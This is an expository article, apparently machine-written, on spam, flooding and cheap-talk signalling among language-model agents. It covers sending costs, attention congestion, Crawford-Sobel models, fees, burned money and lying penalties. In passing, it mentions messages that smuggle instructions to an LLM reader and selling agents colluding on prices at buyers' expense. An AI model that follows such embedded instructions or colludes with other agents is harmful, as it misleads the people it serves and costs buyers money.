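# Mechanisms for deterring spam and cheap-talk flooding in multi-agent systems

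## Why does flooding pay when messages are cheap?

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and today a language model usually drives it. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that interact, often on behalf of different owners. Agents write messages, place bids, publish posts and make requests, and each action takes the sender almost no money or effort. The receivers then use attention and computation to process whatever arrives. Economists and computer scientists have proposed requiring a fee, a refundable deposit, a wait or a computation from the sender for each action to reduce this traffic. Whether these requirements work depends on why senders flood.

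In a market where selling agents write to buying agents, a firm might tell its buying agent to find forty office chairs, and any selling agent that learns the buying agent's address can send it an offer. Researchers expect markets of roughly this kind. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that search, negotiate and pay on behalf of their owners, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) sketches a case where two personal assistants bid against each other for the same holiday accommodation.

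Some of the offers that reach the buying agent will be useful. Others are spam: unrequested messages, sent in bulk, that cost their receivers more than they are worth to them. Flooding means sending so many messages that receivers cannot process them all, and it can happen even if every single message is true. Cheap talk is the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and leave the receiver no way to check them. "Our chairs last fifteen years" is cheap talk if the seller offers no guarantee and the buyer cannot test the claim. (Cheap talk can still inform a receiver when the two sides want similar things.)

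### The break-even rule

A selling agent that cares only about profit compares two quantities. Let p be the chance that a message leads to a sale, g the gain from the sale, and c the cost of sending the message. The message is worth sending when

p × g > c, or equivalently p > c/g.

Language models read and write in text tokens, each a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the token. At an illustrative price of $10 per million text tokens of output, a 300-token offer costs 0.3 cents to write. If each sale brings in $20, the offers cover the cost of writing them as long as more than about one in 6,700 leads to a sale.

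Small models cost far less. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) recorded a list price of $0.03 per million input text tokens for Alibaba's qwen3.7-flash on 24 August 2026. Cache prices in the same study imply $0.20 for OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano and $1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Output normally costs several times as much as input. If we assume a factor of ten for qwen3.7-flash, the same offer costs 0.009 cents, and a $20 sale covers about 222,000 of them. For a seller that runs an open model on its own machines, the cost of hardware and electricity replaces the listed price in c.

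A small model may write worse offers, which lowers its success rate, p. But in this example, p would have to fall by a factor of more than 33 before the more expensive model became better value.

The seller can also write one text and copy it to everyone, which cuts the cost of writing each message to almost nothing. The table compares these cases with paper mail at the US Postal Service's lowest bulk rate in 2008.

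| Way of sending | Cost per message | Messages that a $20 gain covers |
|---|---|---|
| Letter at the lowest US bulk rate, 2008 | 13.1 cents | 153 |
| 300 text tokens, written afresh at $10 per million | 0.3 cents | 6,667 |
| 300 text tokens, written afresh at $0.30 per million | 0.009 cents | 222,222 |
| One text written at $10 per million and copied to 1,000 receivers | 0.0003 cents | 6.7 million |

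The best-known measurement of how low p goes in practice comes from email. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran eight of the relay machines through which Storm passed its orders, and rewrote the links in outgoing messages so that anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the advertised site. Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, they tracked 347.6 million messages for an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them, which led to 10,522 visits to the site. Only 28 visitors reached the purchase page, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent.

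At that rate, a $20 gain per sale covers a sending cost of about 0.00016 cents per message. A language model that wrote every message afresh at 0.3 cents would cost about $37,000 per sale, so blanket mailing only makes financial sense if spammers copy the text and send it from other people's computers. *Spamalytics* takes the persistence of spam as proof that the campaigns were profitable. That inference is reasonable, but nobody saw the spammers' accounts, so the profit was not measured.

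The figures are also dated because they describe people who had not asked for anything and who sat behind spam filters. A buying agent that is looking for chairs and opens every offer of chairs might respond at a rate many thousands of times higher. Under the break-even rule, senders would then do better to write each message individually, and filters built to catch identical copies would miss more of those messages.

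### Who pays for reading

The rule leaves out the receiver's cost. The buying agent's owner pays for each offer as input. At $1.00 per million text tokens, a 300-token offer costs 0.03 cents to read, a tenth of the 0.3 cents the seller paid to write it in the $10 example. But if the seller sends the same text to 10,000 buying agents, their owners pay $3.00 in total to read it, a thousand times what the seller paid to write it.

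Flooding destroys more than it earns when the total cost of reading an offer exceeds the gain from the sales it produces. At the break-even point of the $10 model, 6,667 buying agents read an offer for every sale, and their owners together pay $2.00 for a gain of $20. At the break-even point of the cheap model, 222,222 agents read it, and their owners pay about $67 for the same $20 gain. The seller has no reason to stop because it doesn't pay for the reading.

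A conversation costs more than a single offer because a language model normally has to process the whole exchange again before each reply. If two agents exchange seventeen messages of 300 text tokens each, the reader of the last message processes 5,100 tokens. Over the whole conversation, the agents write 5,100 tokens and read 45,900. Providers reduce this cost by caching text the model has already processed and charging less for it the next time.

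Lee measured what each side pays in such an exchange by having pairs of agents bargain over a software purchase with five open issues. Lee calculated each party's cost separately, using that party's own model, prices and tokenizer. A spending cap ended the run after 1,053 of the 1,215 dialogues planned across three pairs of models and three forms of communication, and Lee later reran one of the forms with 405 more. On the main pair, gpt-5.4-nano against Google's gemini-2.5-flash, a negotiation in plain English took 17.6 turns on average and cost the two parties a combined $0.00735 without caching. If nine tenths of the earlier text came from the cache, the cost fell to $0.00228.

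Twenty dollars would therefore pay for both sides of about 2,700 complete negotiations. Hardly any would succeed, because only one of the 118 English dialogues on this pair ended in agreement. In 41 of those dialogues, no acceptable deal existed by design. A selling agent that opens a hopeless negotiation thus makes the other side pay too.

Lee asked whether agents should agree on a compact notation to save money. When the agents negotiated one first, the main pair's cost fell to 52% of the cost in English, mostly because the talks broke down sooner. On a second pair, Claude Haiku and Qwen Flash, one party's cost fell by 20% while the other's stayed the same. With heavy caching, the first party saved 34% and the second paid 7% more. The study did not look at spam, and its agents were bargaining by arrangement, but it shows that a change in how agents write to each other can cut one side's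 costs and raise the other's.

Within a team of agents, the burden of a message can spread beyond its first reader, because in many designs every message goes into a shared history that all later agents read. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) compared ways of writing to that history on question-answering tasks. With the smallest model tested and one standard set of questions, agents that passed on free-form text and kept all of it used 9,384 text tokens per problem. Agents that passed on only the action, the evidence for it and the result used 6,704 and answered more accurately. These agents were cooperating, but if a careless first reader copied a selling agent's offer into such a history, every later agent would have to read it too.

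### Attention as a common resource

Flooding uses up more than money. A buying agent's owner sets a budget, but the provider may also limit requests per minute, and the model's context window limits how much text it can process at once. When more offers arrive than the agent will read, each additional offer lowers the others' chances of being read.

Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, analysed this problem for human receivers, who become the bottleneck when information is cheap to produce and send. His remedy is to raise the cost of sending. This shifts screening from receivers to senders, who can do it more easily because they already know what their messages contain. An earlier version of the paper names surcharges and auctions as two ways to raise the cost.

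Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, model the receiver's attention as common property, like a fishery that anyone may enter. Senders differ in how much they gain if the receiver reads their message. Rank them from the highest gain to the lowest, and let π(n) be the gain of the last sender that still finds it worthwhile to write, when a share n of all senders do. The receiver opens a quantity φ of messages, chosen at random because they look alike from outside. Each message then has a chance φ/n of being read, and senders keep joining until

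(φ/n) × π(n) = γ,

where γ is the cost of sending. This is the break-even rule again, except that the chance of success now depends on how many others write. A sender that joins takes its own chance into account and ignores the fact that it has reduced everyone else's.

Suppose 1,000 selling agents could each send one offer to a buying agent that reads 100. The expected gain from an offer that gets read falls evenly from $1.00 for the best-placed seller to nothing for the worst. If sending costs 0.3 cents, 971 sellers write, and each offer has a 10.3% chance of being read. After subtracting the cost of sending, the sellers together gain $48.50. If an added charge of 4.7 cents raises the cost of sending to 5 cents, the number of offers falls to 667, the chance of being read rises to 15%, and the offers that get read come from better-placed sellers. The total gain, including the revenue from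 the charge, rises to $64.70.

However, $31.30 of that total is the charge, and the sellers keep only $33.30, less than before. The total therefore improves only if somebody receives the charge. If the system required senders to waste computation instead, every sender would be worse off and the buying agent would still read 100 offers.

In the model, the buying agent reads until the effort of opening one more message equals the average value of the messages that arrive. If the sellers with the most to gain also have the most suitable chairs, the charge raises that average, so the agent reads more and is better off. If suitability is unrelated to the seller's gain, the agent is no better off. In the published version of 2009, Anderson and de Palma summarized the problem by saying that attention depends on the average message and congestion on the marginal sender.

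Van Zandt also finds that a small charge on messages can benefit the sellers who send them, but for a different reason. In his model, each buyer matters more to some sellers than to others, so the charge leads each seller to drop the buyers least likely to be interested. The seller may lose those buyers and still gain overall, because it faces less competition for the buyers it most wants.

Charging senders does not always help. If the buying agent already reads everything it receives and would read more, a charge does harm, and Anderson and de Palma find that a small subsidy for sending would raise total welfare. A buying agent with a cheap model and few correspondents may well be in that position. Paper mail also suggests that a price alone does not end congestion. US bulk mailers paid at least 13.1 cents per item in 2008, yet by Anderson and de Palma's figures, 46% of bulk mail went to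 the landfill or the recycler unopened.

The model also understates how much sellers would send, since it allows each of them only one message. In the worked case, the best-placed seller could send a second copy for 0.3 cents and raise its chance of being read by about 9 percentage points, which is worth 9 cents. The second copy would therefore still be profitable at the 5-cent price. If everyone else kept to one message, it would remain profitable until the price reached about 22 cents, and at that price two thirds of the sellers would send nothing.

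### Three aims of a charge

People who propose charges tend to have one of three things in mind, and the three call for different designs.

The first is less volume. A charge achieves this if it exceeds p × g for enough senders, honest or not. In hiring, for example, Shahidi and colleagues cite press reports that many firms now receive several times more applications than in previous years, because software has made applying so easy. A small fee would reduce the number of applications even if every applicant told the truth.

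Making messages more credible is harder than reducing their volume. Shahidi and colleagues point out that applications and posts used to be valuable partly because they took effort, and they expect platforms to make sending them harder again, for instance by charging per post. But a charge makes a message more believable only if reliable senders will pay it and unreliable ones will not. Suppose that one message in 500 leads to a sale. An honest chair seller with a margin of $20 expects to earn 4 cents per message, while a fraudster who takes $200 and ships nothing expects 40 cents. A charge of 5 cents per message would drive out the honest seller but not the fraudster, so the volume would fall and the average message would become less trustworthy.

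The third aim is to reduce manipulation, meaning messages that mislead the reader or, if the reader is a language model, contain instructions that it then follows. One such message can be enough, so limits on volume do little to prevent manipulation. Storm's operators also sent fake electronic postcards to try to get people to install a hostile program. In the *Spamalytics* experiment, about one postcard message in 265,000 led someone to run the researchers' harmless substitute, a rate nearly 50 times that of the pharmacy's advertisements. At 0.3 cents per message, each infected computer would have cost the sender about $800, against $37,000 for a pharmacy sale. A price set to stop the advertisements could easily have left the postcards profitable.

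## When can a free message be believed?

Charging for messages to make them more credible is only necessary when receivers cannot already believe free ones. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a company that does not know a new employee's ability. It has two jobs to fill, a demanding one that suits high ability and an easy one that suits low ability. If the employee would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the company believes her, because a lie would hurt her too. If the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she claims high ability whether or not she has it, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

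### A seller with a small bias

Most senders fall between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of such cases. A sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

In the chair market, suppose the right grade of chair for an office lies somewhere between 0 (the most basic) and 1 (the most luxurious). The selling agent knows the right grade from past customers. The buying agent wants to order the right grade but knows only that every grade is equally likely. The selling agent wants an order that is higher than the right grade by an amount b, because better chairs earn it more, but not much higher, because the office would send the chairs back. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the grade ordered and the grade that side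 wanted. Both sides know b, the gap between their interests.

An equilibrium is a pair of rules, one for what the seller says in each situation and one for what the buyer orders after each message, where neither side could do better by changing only its own rule. The buyer must also interpret each message correctly, given how the seller uses it.

One equilibrium, which economists call babbling, always exists. The seller's messages are unrelated to what it knows, so the buyer ignores them and orders 0.5, which leaves the seller no reason to prefer one message over another. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that babbling is possible even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin consider that outcome absurd for people who share a language, because listeners normally start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to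 believe it.

Complete honesty is impossible for any b above zero. If the buyer believed exact figures, a seller with b = 0.1 that knew the right grade to be 0.3 would report 0.4. A buyer that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the seller would then add 0.2. As Farrell and Rabin explain, this argument rules out credible messages only if they have to be precise. If the buyer distinguishes only a few broad messages, even the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to benefit the seller.

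With b = 0.1, two messages work. The seller says "low" if the right grade is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The buyer orders the middle of the range, 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the right grade is 0.2, the seller would like an order of 0.3. Saying "low" brings an order 0.15 below that and saying "high" brings one 0.35 above it, so the seller tells the truth. The boundary is at 0.3 because a seller with that grade would like an order of 0.4, halfway between the two orders, and so does not care which message it sends.

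Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for a course at MIT, applies the same condition to every boundary and finds that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length L, then N ranges fill the scale when

N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L has to be positive, so N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The table shows the largest possible number of messages for several values of b. The typical error is the square root of the buyer's average loss.

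| Gap b | Messages | Boundaries | Buyer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

From b = 0.25 upwards, the seller conveys nothing. Below that, both sides gain from talking. At b = 0.1, the seller's average loss is 0.093 if it babbles and 0.041 if it uses two messages. It would be only 0.01 if the seller could somehow bind itself to report the exact truth, so the seller also suffers from being unable to prove its honesty. (The original proof that these equilibria exist contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected it and confirmed the theorem.)

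### Sellers who always want the sale

Much sales talk is like the claims of the employee who wants the better-paid job in every case. If a seller wants the order however bad its chairs are, its praise gives the buyer no information about their quality. Sobel's survey states the general rule that when all senders rank the receiver's possible actions in the same order, the receiver ends up doing the same thing whatever it hears.

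A seller of this kind may still be believed when it says which of its own products is better. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a buyer will buy one of two goods or neither. The value to the buyer of each good, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller names the better good, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Naming the worse good would not raise it more, so the seller has no reason to lie. But it has no positive reason to tell the truth either, and Wolitzky questions how robust the result is. If the seller earned a slightly higher margin on one good and only the seller knew this, it could recommend that good even when the other was better.

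A second informed sender can also keep the first one honest. Suppose two sellers both know the right grade and each has a small bias. If their reports differ, the buyer can respond with an order that neither seller likes, so neither gains by misreporting. A buying agent may therefore learn more from two sellers than from one, as long as they are separate parties who have not coordinated their reports.

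These arrangements are unnecessary when sellers can prove their claims, for example by attaching test results that the buyer can check. The seller with the best chairs will attach its results. The seller with the next-best chairs will then do the same so that the buyer does not assume its chairs are worse than they are, and so on through the lower-quality sellers.

### Talking about plans

Agents also send each other messages about what they are going to do. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues who want to have dinner together but are about to drive off in separate cars. The town has three equally good restaurants. One colleague says, "I'm off to Eatery 2," so the other knows where to go.

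The message is believable for two reasons. She wants him to believe it only if it is true, which Farrell and Rabin call self-signalling. It is also self-committing, because if he believes it, it is in her interest to go there. Two software agents that need to save their work in the same file format are in the same position, so one free message is enough for them to settle on a format.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise has neither property. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners each choose whether to work hard or slack. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, so saying "I will work hard" changes neither partner's choice, even if the other partner believes it.

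The stag hunt is harder to judge. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A hunter who says "I plan to hunt stag" will do so if she thinks the other believes her. But she would like the other to believe it even if she plans to hunt rabbits, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. The economist Robert Aumann concluded that the message is therefore not credible. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to hunt stag.

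Conflicting interests limit how much free messages can help agents coordinate. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms considering whether to enter a market with room for only one. Free messages helped the firms sort out who would enter, but coordination was never complete if their interests conflicted at all. If both firms announce that they will enter, they still haven't settled which of them should stay out.

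### Reputation and repeated dealings

Agents that meet again have another reason to be truthful. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it does not know. The other agent can show that it is reliable only by its actions, so it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information.

The fraud example from the previous section shows how much future business is needed to keep a seller honest. An honest sale earned $20, and taking the money without shipping anything earned $200. Suppose a seller could do either, the buyer never returns after a fraud, and after each honest sale the buyer orders again with probability d. Honesty is then worth 20/(1 − d) dollars in expectation, which exceeds $200 only if d is above 0.9, meaning that the seller expects more than ten orders in total.

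Sobel's theory also describes when an agent with a good record may do best to exploit it. In the example, a seller that learns the next order will be the last does best to defraud the buyer. The buyer's threat to leave must also be believable. If the fraudulent seller is still the cheapest, the buyer may forgive it, and a seller that expects forgiveness has less to fear. A reputation also means little if the seller can return the next day under a new name.

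Repeated dealings can also make free talk harmful to outsiders. Farrell and Rabin consider two rival firms, one of which says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The proposal is not self-signalling, because each firm would like its rival to cut output even if it did not intend to cut its own. Nevertheless, they note that experiments generally support the antitrust rules against such conversations. Selling agents that can message each other freely might likewise coordinate prices at the buyers' expense.

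### What language-model agents do with free messages

The theory assumes agents that lie whenever it pays. People are more honest than that, and nothing guarantees that language models behave like either.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents played simple games for ten rounds, each agent choosing A or B in every round. In half of the pairs, the agents exchanged non-binding, one-sentence messages before choosing. The agents used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2), all far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The experiment covered all 96 combinations of the four models, four games and six descriptions of the situation (such as a business deal or a team project). Each combination had 100 pairs with messages and 100 without,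 for a total of 19,200 pairs.

The table shows what an agent earned for each pair of choices, and how often both agents chose A.

| Game | Both A | A against B | B against A | Both B | Rounds with both A, no messages | Rounds with both A, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 42% | 72% |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 48% | 75% |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 56% | 83% |
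| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 58% | 83% |

Average earnings rose in all four games, by 0.40 points per agent per round in the prisoner's dilemma and by 1.04 in Harmony. The rise in the prisoner's dilemma does not contradict Farrell and Rabin, because their partners meet only once, while these agents played repeatedly and did not know when the game would end.

The study mainly measured how often an agent changed its choice from one round to the next. Messages cut this rate from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Across the 96 combinations of model, game and description, the rate fell by a statistically significant amount in 71 and rose significantly in five. All five increases occurred with Falcon or Gemma when the game was described as social or as teamwork.

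The size of the drop varied widely between models. The rate fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only by 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Without messages, Qwen and Granite mostly alternated between A and B. Even in Harmony, where A earns more whatever the other agent does, Qwen switched in 99.8% of cases. The researchers suggest that a model might tend not to repeat its last answer, though they did not test this. If so, much of the average drop comes from messages disrupting this tendency in two small models.

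To test whether the content of the messages mattered, the researchers replayed 38,400 decisions from the games with messages, changed only the latest message, and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. A few irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the sky, reduced it by 7.4 points when the prompt presented them as unrelated text, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt presented them as a message from the partner. Qwen therefore responded both to what the text said and to who had apparently sent it.

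The other models gave weaker results. Irrelevant text steadied Falcon about as much as a real message did, and Gemma and Granite behaved almost the same with the latest message as without it. Granite's large drop over whole games must have come from something else, perhaps earlier messages or the agent's own statements.

A further test combined the partner's last choice with one of two standard messages, a promise to seek mutual benefit or an announcement that the partner would put its own score first. In all four models, the effect of the message depended on the partner's last choice, as one would expect if agents judge talk by past behaviour. Gemma, for example, was 11.9 points more likely to switch after the selfish message than after the friendly one when the partner had played A, but 24.3 points less likely when the partner had played B.

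These results don't show that the agents kept their promises, because an agent that promised A in every round and always played B would count as perfectly stable. Both agents also knew all the payoffs, so the experiment tested talk about plans but not about hidden information, which the sender has in Crawford and Sobel's model. Lorè and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for larger models, longer games or other ways of communicating.

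### What a charge does to useful talk

A flat charge does not bring the interests of sender and receiver closer. In the chair example with b = 0.1, adding the same fee to "low" and "high" leaves the boundary at 0.3, so the buyer learns exactly as much as before. Kartik makes the related point in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* that burnt money costs every type of sender the same. Paying can reveal something only if some senders gain more than others from being heard.

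However, a charge can also deter messages that receivers would have believed. *Cheap Talk*, Dean's (2017) lecture notes from Columbia University, describes villagers who each gain 1 from a hunt, but only if all of them take part. Each villager privately knows their own cost of hunting. Some costs are above 1, so a villager who sets out may find that someone else has stayed home. Dean shows that without talk, nobody hunts. If the villagers can first say "yes" or "no" for free, those with costs below 1 say "yes", and the hunt goes ahead if everyone says "yes".

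Suppose ten villagers have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1.1. With free talk, the hunt takes place 39% of the time and is worth 1.9 on average to the whole village. If each "yes" carries a charge and silence counts as "no", the hunt takes place at most 28% of the time at a charge of 0.01, and never at 0.02. A villager whose cost is 0.96 would gain only 0.04 from a hunt that will probably not happen, so the charge is enough to keep that villager quiet. This makes the hunt less likely for everyone else, and more villagers drop out until nobody says "yes". The ten charges would have totaled at most 0.2, about a tenth of what the village loses.

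## When does a costly message prove something?

A reputation can make free messages believable, but a sender can build one only by dealing with the same receivers repeatedly. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies senders who appear too rarely to do so. A job applicant knows her own ability, meets a given employer once, and would claim high ability whether or not she had it. Spence argued that a visible and costly action, such as getting a degree, can take the place of a reputation. His model shows what condition the cost must meet for the employer to learn from the action.

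### Spence's job market

An employer is hiring from two groups of workers but cannot tell them apart. Workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer, and workers in the other are worth 2. Any worker can get an amount y of education, which in this example adds nothing to productivity. It costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, in money, time and effort.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody then has a reason to acquire any amount other than 0 or y*. The less productive workers stay uneducated if

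1 > 2 − y*,

and the more productive ones get the education if

2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y* lies between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that its educated workers are worth 2 and the others 1, as it expected, so it has no reason to change its rule. In this range, y* works as a separating charge, meaning one that one type of sender will pay and another will not.

Both groups would gain the same higher wage, so they behave differently only because education costs them different amounts. Spence shows that if it cost everyone y, the employer could never learn anything from it.

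The employer sorts workers equally well at any y* between 1 and 2, so raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 only makes the more productive workers spend more on education. That spending is a burnt cost, which the sender bears and nobody receives.

The waste can leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are equally large and nobody can get an education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. When education is available and y* = 1.5, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones keep 1.25 after paying for their education. If only a tenth of workers are more productive, the average wage without education is 1.1, so the more productive workers are better off when education is available.

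A costly requirement can also persist without proving anything. Suppose the groups are equally large and the employer believes that anyone with less than 0.4 units of education is worth 1, while the rest are an even mix worth 1.5 on average. Every worker then finds it worthwhile to get 0.4 units. The employer learns nothing about who is productive, and because everyone complies, it never discovers what a worker without the education is worth. Similarly, an online market could keep a small fee that every seller pays only because not paying would look suspicious.

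Even when costs differ in the right way, a signal may fail to separate the two groups if it isn't available in a suitable amount. In Spence's example, workers can acquire only one or three units of education. One unit is too little to deter the less productive workers, and three are too many to be worthwhile for the more productive ones.

He also shows that an employer can hold two visibly different groups to different standards even when their abilities and costs are the same. For example, the employer might require 1.1 units from men and 1.9 from women. Each rule sorts its group correctly, so the employer never sees evidence against either rule. A buying agent could similarly come to demand more proof from sellers on one platform than from equally good sellers on another.

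### A flat fee for every message

A platform that charges the same fee for every message removes the difference in costs that Spence's model relies on. The fee can still separate good senders from bad ones if the good ones gain more from being read.

Suppose that good offers succeed half the time, poor offers succeed 5% of the time, and each success earns the sender 10. A good sender expects to earn 5 per message and a poor sender 0.5, so any fee between 0.5 and 5 keeps the good senders and drives out the poor ones. In general, a flat fee f separates the two types when

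p(good) × g(good) > f > p(poor) × g(poor),

where p is the chance of success and g is the gain from it.

A deceiver like the fraudulent chair seller also succeeds 5% of the time but earns 200 when it does, so it will pay up to 10 per message. The table shows what happens when 100 senders of each kind each consider sending one message.

| Fee | Who sends | Messages | Share from good senders |
|---|---|---|---|
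| None | Good, poor and deceiving senders | 300 | 33% |
| Between 0.5 and 5 | Good and deceiving senders | 200 | 50% |
| Between 5 and 10 | Deceiving senders only | 100 | 0% |
| Above 10 | Nobody | 0 | – |

No flat fee removes the deceivers and keeps the good senders. Raising the fee from 3 to 6 leaves only fraudulent messages, though it also cuts the volume by half, which could be mistaken for progress against spam.

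The success rates in this example also depend on what buyers do. Poor offers succeed only 5% of the time because buyers read them and reject most of them. If buyers took the fee as proof of quality and stopped checking, poor offers would succeed more often, and at a fee of 2, poor senders would come back once their success rate passed 20%. So the fee spares buyers many poor offers only while they keep checking the ones that arrive. The fee does little about claims that buyers cannot check before paying, which are the claims a deceiver makes.

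### Burning money as well as talking

Senders can also choose how much to spend. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) extends Crawford and Sobel's model of free messages by letting the sender also burn money in public.

The chair seller wants an order 0.1 above the right grade, and this gap leaves it only two credible free messages. Suppose instead that the buyer judges the grade by how much the seller burns, and that to signal a grade the seller must burn 0.2 times that grade, in the same units as its losses. A seller that knows the right grade is 0.5 burns 0.1 and gets an order of 0.5. It would prefer an order of 0.6, but it would have to burn another 0.02 to gain only 0.01. The same calculation holds at every grade, so the buyer learns the exact grade from the amount burnt.

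Every seller pays the same price for the same order, so sellers separate because they gain different amounts from it. A seller whose right grade is 0.8 gains 0.15 from an order of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and has to burn an extra 0.06 to get it. A seller whose right grade is 0.5 would be worse off with the larger order even if it were free.

The seller pays heavily for this precision. The table compares the average losses of the two sides in this example.

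| How the seller communicates | Buyer's average loss | Seller's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling, which the buyer ignores | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Two free messages | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Burning 0.2 times the grade | 0 | 0.110 |

The seller would therefore be better off if the buyer ignored it. It burns money only because the buyer would otherwise assume the lowest grade. The seller also loses more than the buyer gains, so replacing free talk with burnt money leaves them worse off in total.

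Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem and proved a variant that keeps some of its implications. He also showed that if free words can't influence the receiver on their own, they can't do so when the sender also burns money. A chair seller with a gap of 0.25 or more, which is too wide for free words to work, can reveal the grade by burning money, but its words add nothing.

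### Charging only for lies

An honest sender bears a much smaller cost if the cost depends on whether its message is true. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analysed a sender that wants the receiver to overestimate it and bears a cost for misrepresenting what it knows. That cost may be a fine after a tax audit, the time and money a manager spends falsifying accounts, or the dislike many people have of lying.

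Suppose the buying agent inspects the chairs on delivery and makes the seller pay ten times the square of any exaggeration. A seller with a gap of 0.1 then overstates the grade by 0.01, away from the two ends of the scale. The buyer expects this, subtracts 0.01 and orders the right grade. Overstating by 0.02 would bring the order closer to what the seller wants, a gain of 0.0019, but would add 0.003 to its penalty.

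More generally, if b is the gap and the penalty is k times the square of the exaggeration, the seller overstates by b/k and pays b²/k. With k = 10, it pays 0.001 and loses about 0.011 in total, a tenth of what it loses by burning money. A harsher penalty reduces what sellers pay because they exaggerate less.

In this example, the seller exaggerates without fooling the buyer. Kartik finds that when lying is costly, the sender almost always claims to be better than it would if the receiver already knew the truth. Near the top of the scale, sellers run out of higher claims to make, so several make the same claim and the buyer cannot tell them apart.

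A penalty for lies can also deter the deceiver that earns 200 per success. If buyers prove half of all frauds, a penalty above 400 per proven fraud makes deception unprofitable, and honest senders pay nothing unless they are penalized by mistake. An honest sale earns only 10, so a penalty of 400 would drive honest senders out if it wrongly hit more than one sale in 40. The platform must also be able to collect the penalty from a sender that has just committed fraud.

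### Waste and honesty in biology

Biologists have argued for decades about whether honest signals have to be wasteful. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is convincing because only a healthy male can survive with such a handicap. Many biologists doubted this until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In the model, each male chooses how much to advertise based on his quality, and females infer his quality from the advertising. Honest advertising can be stable if more of it harms a weak male more, relative to what he gains, than it harms a strong one. This is close to Spence's condition. Biologists widely took the result to mean that Zahavi had been right and that honest signals must be costly.

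Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom showed in 2001 that signals can stay honest without costing honest senders anything, even when the two sides' interests conflict. One of their examples is based on Grafen's own game. The signals stay honest because a sender would bear a cost if it deviated. Suppose that a dark patch of feathers costs nothing to grow and makes rivals give way, which is worth 3 to any bird. If strong birds attack weak ones that wear the patch, at a cost of 5 to the weak bird, only strong birds gain from it. A biologist who measured the signal's cost to honest birds would find none, although the threat of attack makes the signal reliable.

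Lachmann and his colleagues applied the same reasoning to human language. Words take almost no effort to produce, but they can be reliable among people with conflicting interests if listeners can detect and punish lies. The chair seller that is penalized for exaggerating is in a similar position.

Dustin Penn and Számadó went further in a 2020 review, arguing that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They argued that Grafen's model did not vindicate Zahavi, because its signals are honest as a result of trade-offs that differ between strong and weak males, not as a result of waste. Part of the dispute is about what "handicap" should mean, since Grafen's model allows costly honest signals on either reading. But the criticism matters for anyone designing a deterrent to spam, because requiring every agent to burn computation before sending a message makes messages more trustworthy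 only if the requirement is less worthwhile for dishonest agents to meet than for honest ones.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

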